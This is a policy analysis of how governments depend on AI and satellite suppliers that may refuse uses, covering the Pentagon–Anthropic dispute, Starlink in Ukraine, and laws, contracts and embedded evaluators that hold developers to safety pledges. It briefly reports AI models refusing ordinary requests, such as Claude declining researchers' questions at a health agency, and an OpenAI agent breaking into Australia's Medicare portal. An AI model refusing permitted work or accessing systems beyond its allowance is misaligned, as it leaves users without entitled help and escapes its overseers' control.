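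Contingency planning is part of running a company well, so a memo listing what executives could do if a rival released a dangerous model does not prove bad faith. Such a memo is much more troubling if it names the event that would end the pledge and the person who would give the order, because the company has then made most of the decision in advance. None of the leaked OpenAI emails does this.

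## Two governments whose supplier refused a use: the Pentagon and Ukraine

Leaked emails can show that a company has kept an option open. Two disputes over military technology come closer to showing what happens to a government when a company uses such an option. In 2022 SpaceX refused to extend its Starlink satellite internet service for a Ukrainian naval attack near Crimea. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

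Both companies were limiting what a customer could do with a product, and neither broke a safety pledge by refusing. But each government had built its supplier's product into its military operations and then had to ask whether the product would work when needed. Anthropic was holding to limits the Pentagon had in writing from the start, whereas Ukrainian commanders learned of SpaceX's limits during an operation.

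### From the contract to the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into its work, and it made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI that summer. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts the two sides mostly did not dispute.

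Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance with the limits in force.

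The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

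Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's revised safety policy, which no longer included its general pledge to pause, took effect. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

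Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Formal designations under two laws followed on 3 March.

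On 2 March Michael signed the memo that described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. The negotiations continued, and on the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The fears on each side

In his memo, Michael described the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also objected to the offer Anthropic's leaders had made in December to let the military call the company and ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as giving the company a role in approving operations.

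The fear became more concrete during the winter, when an Anthropic executive, talking to another software supplier, questioned the use of Claude in a completed military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no step that Anthropic had taken to stop it. Still, a commander might reasonably wonder whether the company would question the next operation before it began.

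Another argument for the government was that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no control over a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeal, argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

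Anthropic feared entrapment. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", Claude could have been involved in a wrongful killing or a surveillance programme that the company had specifically warned against. Compulsion under the Defense Production Act would have drawn Anthropic in without its consent.

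Each side's effort to protect itself increased the other's fear, much as in Snyder's alliance dilemma. The Pentagon wanted an unconditional commitment because a conditional one might fail in a crisis, but the firmer the commitment, the less control Anthropic would have over where Claude was used. The talks could have broken down even if both sides were acting in good faith.

The government's order, not Anthropic, caused the disruption that followed. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies had dropped Claude, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had told its teams to pause funded work that used it. A defence contractor that had written software with Claude did not know whether it could still deliver it. The Pentagon could justify a planned six-month removal as better than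 a refusal in battle, but that doesn't explain why a housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude.

Dropping the model was also hard for the military, which depended heavily on a supplier it calls a threat. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

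### The terms that rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. Shortly before the meeting, Axios reported that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the government broke with Anthropic.

OpenAI published extracts from its agreement with the Pentagon. They allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a provision against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would provide the models only through the cloud and keep control of its safety systems.

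OpenAI's restriction on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's because it depends partly on Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the department can change, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Anthropic's ban would have remained in force whatever the directive required. Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in a memo to staff that the press obtained, though he was writing about a competitor that had just won the work his company had lost.

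If OpenAI's arrangement works as the company described, however, OpenAI has more technical power to block a request than Anthropic had, because it hosts the service and runs safety software on it. Anthropic handed over its model and could not see the military's requests. The Pentagon therefore seems to have cared less about whether a company could stop an operation than about whether it had conceded that the government should decide.

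A model can still refuse a request because of its training, even if its developer has agreed to "all lawful uses", so a government that secures that term may wrongly believe it has removed the risk of refusal. The US government argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. By that argument, Anthropic's signature would not have removed the risk.

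### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Section 3252 of Title 10, the law at issue in Lin's case, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. It defines the danger as the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Lin held that this meant covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not agree to. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

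She also found little evidence to support the fear of a shutdown. The government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off a model once it is running on military systems, or that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it. By August the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

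The Pentagon had also skipped some of the law's safeguards. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he did not discuss any in his letters. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead.

On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed to Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and to a passage in Michael's memo on its statements to the press. She took Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal, sent just after the designation, as further evidence that the stated security reasons were a pretext.

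Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon could stop using Claude, choose another supplier and end its contracts lawfully. But it could not use section 3252 to impose a government-wide ban, or tell private companies to cut off Anthropic in business unrelated to the military. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order that boycott.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

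The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). In April, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation two to one.

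Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The decision depended on the word "manipulate" in FASCSA, which covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product's design or operation in a way that denies, disrupts or otherwise affects how it works. Katsas considered it manipulation that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. RedState reported that he regarded this manipulation as a "certainty" rather than merely a risk.

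The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but they held that the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press report in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A soldier whose software won't carry out an order is in the same danger whatever the developer's motive.

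According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited two episodes as evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Because national security was involved, it interpreted ambiguous parts of the law in the government's favour.

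Lin's account of what appear to be the same episodes is milder. She says the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the one made for national security work, and that Anthropic helped fix the problem once it found out. In her account of the operation, the executive's question led to no attempt to stop anything. So the evidence that Claude would fail in combat was weak, but Katsas needed only a reasonable basis for worrying that it might.

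Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She wrote that FASCSA does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Steptoe explains that she thought FASCSA required the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252.

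| | Section 3252 (Lin's case) | FASCSA (the D.C. Circuit's case) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct matters | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct matters | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Manipulation that denies, disrupts or otherwise affects how a product works |
| Must the motive be bad? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
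| Effect | Blocks the ban across the government and the boycott by contractors | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |

### Where the two courts disagree

The different wording explains how Anthropic could fall outside one law and inside the other. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's view that section 3252 required a bad motive. But it doesn't explain why the courts disagreed over free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had substantially motivated the government. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that the Pentagon was entitled to do so. Lin had stronger grounds for finding retaliation because the measures she reviewed were much broader and included the angry posts by Trump and Hegseth, but the courts were judging the same officials in the same week.

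They also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin thought the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting, since the matter was not urgent. The D.C. Circuit thought prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough.

Each court was partly right on the technical question. Lin was right that Anthropic could not access a military computer and switch Claude off. But a model can refuse a request without any outside signal. If training has made it tend to refuse to help select targets, that tendency will remain in a system with no connection to Anthropic. The Pentagon's tests should catch refusals in tasks that testers think of, but might miss them in situations nobody anticipated.

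However, that argument applies to every large language model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests. If trained refusals make a supplier a risk under FASCSA, the Pentagon could exclude any of them, and only the department's choice singles out Anthropic. The majority might answer that an unresolved dispute over terms made Claude more likely to refuse. That distinction is fair, but it makes the other suppliers' position depend on continued agreement with the Pentagon.

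Michael's email of 4 March also matters less under FASCSA than it did to Lin. Although the email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might poison its software, it fits the belief that Anthropic's terms were the problem and that better terms would solve it.

### The cost of stating a limit openly

Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November the government opposed a full-court rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for Law360.

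Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample for a forecast. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

Until it does, Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain but not from the rest of the government. The scope of the exclusion is also unsettled. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly, and that some of the Pentagon's instructions to contractors might go further than FASCSA allows. Michael told CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development,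 although RedState lists it among the uses Anthropic permits the military.

The ruling could also make other governments' suppliers less candid. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objected that the decision increases uncertainty for contractors. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, but the incentive it points to is real. Anthropic stated its limits in writing, and the Pentagon used them as evidence against it. A competitor with the same reservations might now sign an "all lawful uses" clause, say nothing, and decide what to do when a troubling request arrives. That would be worse for the Pentagon than a stated limit it dislikes, because it would not know that the supplier might refuse.

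A supplier that signed the clause could be in breach of contract if its model later refused a lawful request, and the remedies might be severe. The clause would therefore deter a supplier that expected to refuse often, but probably not one that thought the question would never come up.

### How Ukraine came to depend on Starlink

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and on the same day hacked Viasat, a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink terminals, the small dishes that connect users to SpaceX's satellites. Musk replied within hours that the service was active.

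The arrangement began with an exchange on social media, and Starlink soon carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications, including video from drones that directed artillery. By autumn the country had about 20,000 terminals, some of them donated by SpaceX. In a letter to the Pentagon that CNN reported in October 2022, SpaceX said other governments and donors had paid for all or part of about 85% of the terminals, and it asked the Pentagon to take over the funding. Musk then said SpaceX would keep paying.

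In *Private infrastructure in geopolitical conflicts*, Joscha Abels (2024) studied Starlink as a case of private ownership of infrastructure that a state needs in wartime. SpaceX can switch the service on or off for small areas, so it could decide where an army was able to communicate.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink and lost their connection as they approached. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Many people still repeat this version.

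Isaacson withdrew the claim within days of the first published extract. Musk said that SpaceX had never activated the service in that area and that he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to do so. Isaacson then explained that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that coverage reached Crimea. On the best evidence, SpaceX declined to extend its service and did not cut it off.

Musk gave two reasons for refusing. He said that activating Starlink for the attack would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He also said that American sanctions on Crimea barred the company from providing service there without US government approval, and that he would have complied if the president had ordered him to. The first is a fear of entrapment, like Anthropic's. The second is a legal limit that anyone could have looked up, so Ukrainian planners might have foreseen the gap,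 though they evidently didn't.

The correction applies only to Crimea. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an actual shutdown in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the southern region of Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said it affected parts of Kherson and Donetsk. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Soldiers lost contact with drones, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav stalled. Ukraine took the town later that autumn.

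SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong. The report's sources were anonymous, but the Financial Times had reported sudden Starlink failures along the front in October 2022. SpaceX may not have intended those failures. It blocked service in occupied areas so that Russian troops could not use it, and its map of permitted areas might have lagged behind a fast advance. The claim of a deliberate order at Kherson is therefore well supported but not proven.

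| Place and time | What is documented | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Near Crimea, September 2022 | Starlink was inactive there, and Musk refused a request to activate it | How far sanctions, rather than fear of escalation, decided the matter |
| Kherson and Donetsk, late September to October 2022 | Ukrainian troops lost service during an advance | Whether Musk ordered it, as Reuters' sources said |
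| Across Ukraine, late October 2022 | About 1,300 terminals went offline in a dispute over payment, according to CNN | Little |

In Snyder's terms, the refusal near Crimea was a failure to give support that a partner had expected. A shutdown around Kherson would be closer to reneging, because soldiers there were already using the service. The difference matters to a government because it can prevent the first by asking exactly where a service works, but asking in advance would not have protected it from an order that Musk had not yet given.

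### What changed by 2026

SpaceX gradually made its position more public. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, and that it had never intended the service for offensive purposes. By then, Starlink's terms stated that the product was not designed for use in weapons. This was a published limit, but a very loose one, because it did not specify which drone flights SpaceX would permit or where.

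In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink services in Ukraine, but it did not disclose the terms. Poland was paying for many of the other terminals, at about $50 million a year according to its foreign minister. A company has more to lose by breaking a paid contract with the Pentagon than by ending a donation.

Ukraine's dependence on Starlink brought a different worry in February 2025, when Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off its access while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. In March he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned the system off, but promised never to do so. The promise was not binding, and his statement about the front line was probably more informative because it showed Ukraine and everyone else how much bargaining power he had.

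Ukraine had limited success in finding an alternative. Germany paid for service from Eutelsat, a European satellite operator, but in April 2025 fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine were using it, compared with about 50,000 using Starlink. A backup that small could keep some headquarters connected, but not the whole army.

The largest change came in early 2026, after Russian forces began fitting smuggled Starlink terminals to attack drones. Fedorov, who had become defence minister in January, arranged with SpaceX to introduce a "white list". Ukrainian users registered their terminals, and SpaceX disconnected all others in the country, including those that Russian units had come to rely on.

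Ukraine's government now helps decide who can use the service on its territory, which it could not do in 2022, but SpaceX still turns access on and off. The arrangement worked partly because both sides wanted the same thing. There has since been no comparable public test of what happens when SpaceX objects to a Ukrainian operation.

### Which government was better able to prepare

| | The Pentagon and Anthropic | Ukraine and SpaceX in 2022 |
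|---|---|---|
| Where the limit was stated | In the usage policy for military customers | In no coverage map that Ukraine's planners are known to have had |
| When the government learned of it | Before it signed the 2025 agreement | When the drones lost their connection |
| Who could enforce it | The Pentagon had to comply on its own, since Anthropic could not see its use | SpaceX, from its own control system |
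| Other suppliers | OpenAI, Google and xAI | None of comparable size |
| What the company feared | Unreliable weapons and new forms of surveillance | Taking part in an escalation of the war |

The Pentagon was in a much better position to prepare. It knew which two uses Anthropic had excluded and could have given that work to another supplier while keeping Claude for logistics or translation. If moving a task to another model takes six months, the time Trump allowed for the phase-out, an office that discovers the limit during an operation will spend six months without a replacement. An office can avoid this gap by reading the limit when it signs the contract and moving the task before it needs the excluded use.

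Even a few days' notice would have helped Ukraine. If its navy had known where coverage ended, it could have given the drones another means of control, chosen a target within the coverage area or postponed the attack. It would still have lacked a second network, but it would not have discovered the coverage limit by losing the drones.

In wartime, publishing a service's limits also reveals them to the enemy. A public map of Starlink's coverage would have shown the Russian navy where it was safe. But SpaceX could have shown the map to Ukraine alone, much as the United States put its conditions to the Nationalist government on Taiwan in secret notes. A government relying on a service needs to know its limits, and private disclosure is enough for that.

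A stated limit can also leave room for discretion that is not obvious from its wording. Anthropic banned lethal autonomous warfare, but it was unclear how much human involvement would take a weapon out of that category. The ban might or might not cover a drone that a person launches towards an area and that picks its own target there. Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions by telephone added to the uncertainty, because the Pentagon could not know in advance how the company would answer. A written list of examples would have helped both sides more than a general phrase and case-by-case answers by phone.

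Discretion has one advantage for a customer, which is that the supplier may agree to help, as SpaceX could have done. A fixed ban rules that out, and a government with no other supplier may prefer an uncertain chance of help to a certain refusal. This is reasonable for a country fighting for survival, provided that it doesn't plan an operation as if the supplier had already agreed.

The Pentagon made little use of the advance notice it had. As Lin observed, it could have bought from other suppliers for the uses the two limits ruled out. Instead, it tried to remove the limits and then to punish the company. The Pentagon considered buying elsewhere inadequate because Hegseth objected in principle to a supplier holding any veto, and because a model that might refuse one task could create doubt about others. Advance notice gives a government time to prepare, but the government can still reject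 the limit.

### How far the comparison reaches

The contrast does not prove that written limits are better, because the two governments differed in too many other ways. Both companies are based in the United States, which could threaten to compel or exclude Anthropic and had other frontier developers under contract. Ukraine was fighting an invasion, depended on the only network of its kind, and had no authority over SpaceX. It would have been more exposed than the Pentagon even if SpaceX had published every limit in advance.

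These two disputes are a poor sample because they became famous by going badly. If many suppliers tell a ministry about a restriction and agree on an alternative, refusals are less dangerous than these cases suggest. But there may also be governments that lost a service, feared losing more and kept quiet about it.

The evidence on motives is also better for the Pentagon dispute than for Starlink. Anthropic's emails and the Pentagon's memo are in a court record that each side could challenge. The public evidence on Starlink comes from Musk's own explanations, a biographer's corrected account and anonymous sources, so it is harder to tell whether the refusal was a considered policy or a decision Musk made himself one evening.

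A government is more likely to notice a limit on military use than an abandoned safety pledge. The Pentagon wanted the uses that Anthropic refused, so it was certain to discover the limit and complain. When a developer quietly drops a safety test, the product usually works as well as before, so the officials who use it every day may have no reason to notice.

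## What makes a pledge harder to leave, and reliance safer

A government worried that a company will quietly abandon its safety pledge can make the pledge harder to abandon, improve its own chance of noticing, or reduce how much it would lose if that happened. American states have started with the first approach, by turning the safety frameworks that developers already publish into legal duties.

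### State laws that bind a developer to its own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same nine words. All three laws apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage.

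The words "comply with" matter most because they now let a state attorney general sue a company that ignores its own published threshold. Previously, the company risked little more than criticism.

| Law | Framework duty starts | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Highest penalty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None required |
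| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Annual audit |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes, so a fine of that size would not deter it from dropping a safeguard that delayed a major release. A lawsuit could still hurt the developer by causing bad publicity and making documents public.

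A developer can also weaken its framework and then comply with the new version. The laws list ten subjects a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could replace "we will stop training" with "we will consider stopping" as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

That deadline runs from the date of the change, so officials may learn about it too late. A developer might weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the new text on 31 March. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the release date, which would give officials some warning. A change that affected only training could stay hidden for the full 30 days. An attorney general might argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another,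 but the laws are unclear on this.

Companies can keep their boldest promises out of the frameworks they publish to comply with the law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped its general pause pledge, which may not have changed anything California could enforce.

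California's SB 53 bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a developer's executives had already agreed to drop a pledge when they published it, the state could use this ban against the company. The state would first have to find out about the agreement, and the law excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

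The law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to check whether a developer was following its framework. An earlier version of California's bill would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement after opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois lawmakers kept the audit requirement in their bill, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

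From 2028, Illinois will require an auditor to report each year whether a developer has substantially complied with the law. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there, and can send the state a redacted report. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework was strong enough.

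Employees may notice a broken promise before an auditor does. California and Illinois protect staff who report a violation or a serious danger, but New York's law has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The protections cover employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical incidents, so an accountant who found a memo about abandoning a pledge would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

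The reporting duties would probably not have helped Australia after an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal. The laws count a loss of control as a critical incident only if it injures or kills someone, causes catastrophic harm, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Even when an incident qualifies, the company reports it to the state, which may pass the report on but has no duty to tell a foreign government.

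Federal policy could weaken all three laws. President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and New York's and California's laws could be prime targets, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to depart from its framework, California could not enforce the framework on that point.

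### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act puts safety duties in law, so a developer that weakened its own framework would still have to meet them. Under Article 55, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Act presumes such a risk when training has used more than 10^25 calculations.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's limit.

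Most leading developers, though not Meta, have signed a code of practice that they can use to show compliance. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an updated framework within five business days, which is much better notice than the American states receive.

The main weakness is that "mitigate" can mean many things, so a company could spend years in court arguing that it had done enough. Enforcement is also up to the Commission, so a national government that wants action has to persuade it. A company can avoid the rules by keeping a product out of Europe, as Meta did with a version of its Llama model in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. The Commission's fining power is too recent to have much of a record.

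### Deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a broken promise even if no AI law covers it, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Londono argued in his article on the Joint Commitment that public commitments could allow the FTC to punish companies that break them.

The FTC's record on privacy promises gives some support to this argument. The FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about privacy, and in 2012 it finalised an order prohibiting further deception. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The large penalty came only after the second breach, and a government that had relied on the first promise would have needed protection much sooner.

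Deception law covers safety pledges less well than privacy promises. The FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker promised to withhold a dangerous model. A company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. Deception law is better suited to cases where a company hid its option to leave, because a promise that executives already intended to break was misleading from the start.

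Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted in October that the FTC had opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers. The FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, so the inquiry may do more to reveal hidden plans than to punish anyone. But the president appoints the commissioners, and Trump has said he prefers self-policing. A foreign government can't bring a case under the FTC Act and would have to use its own consumer law.

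### Contract terms on notice, continuity and permitted use

A government that buys a developer's product can set its own terms in the contract. Those terms can make a pledge harder to abandon, and a transition period can reduce the government's loss if the developer abandons it anyway. The contract can't stop the developer from selling an unsafe model to others.

Continuity clauses already exist in other fields. A long-standing clause in American federal service contracts requires a supplier to help for up to 90 days after the contract ends, so that a successor can take over. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires contracts for critical computing services to include a "mandatory adequate transition period". A ministry that depends on a model could ask for a similar clause. If the ministry needs six months to move its work to another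 model, a 90-day clause would leave it without a tool for about three months.

A contract can also protect a single customer when a developer rewrites its framework. If the contract names a dated version, the developer has to honour that version until the contract ends. A notice term could require 90 days' warning before the developer changes its usage policy. The contract could include a written list of examples of permitted uses, which the Pentagon and Anthropic lacked.

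Contracts fail when a supplier would rather pay damages than perform, or when a court can award money only after the operation has gone wrong. The supplier's home government can also prevent it from performing, as the export controls on Mythos and Fable showed. A government outside the United States should therefore ask what would happen if the US government blocked the service, and should not assume that any contract clause could keep it running.

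### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded" evaluators could read internal discussions and watch models being trained, so they might notice a broken promise before a release.

The companies were more guarded in negotiations. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people who said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The companies reasonably feared that an evaluator might pass secrets to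 a competitor, but much of what they wanted to protect could also be relevant to a model's risks.

Anthropic has since done much of what it promised. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, has much narrower access and needs approval to publish.

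Anthropic does not let METR see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The last exclusion could keep METR from learning that executives are considering abandoning a pledge, because they will often involve their lawyers in those discussions. METR could find that staff had skipped a test but miss a plan to skip the next one.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell objected that banks have larger, rotating teams and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank inspectors also have legal authority, whereas Anthropic has offered METR access voluntarily.

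Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was less independent. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and agreed to pay Faculty directly. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

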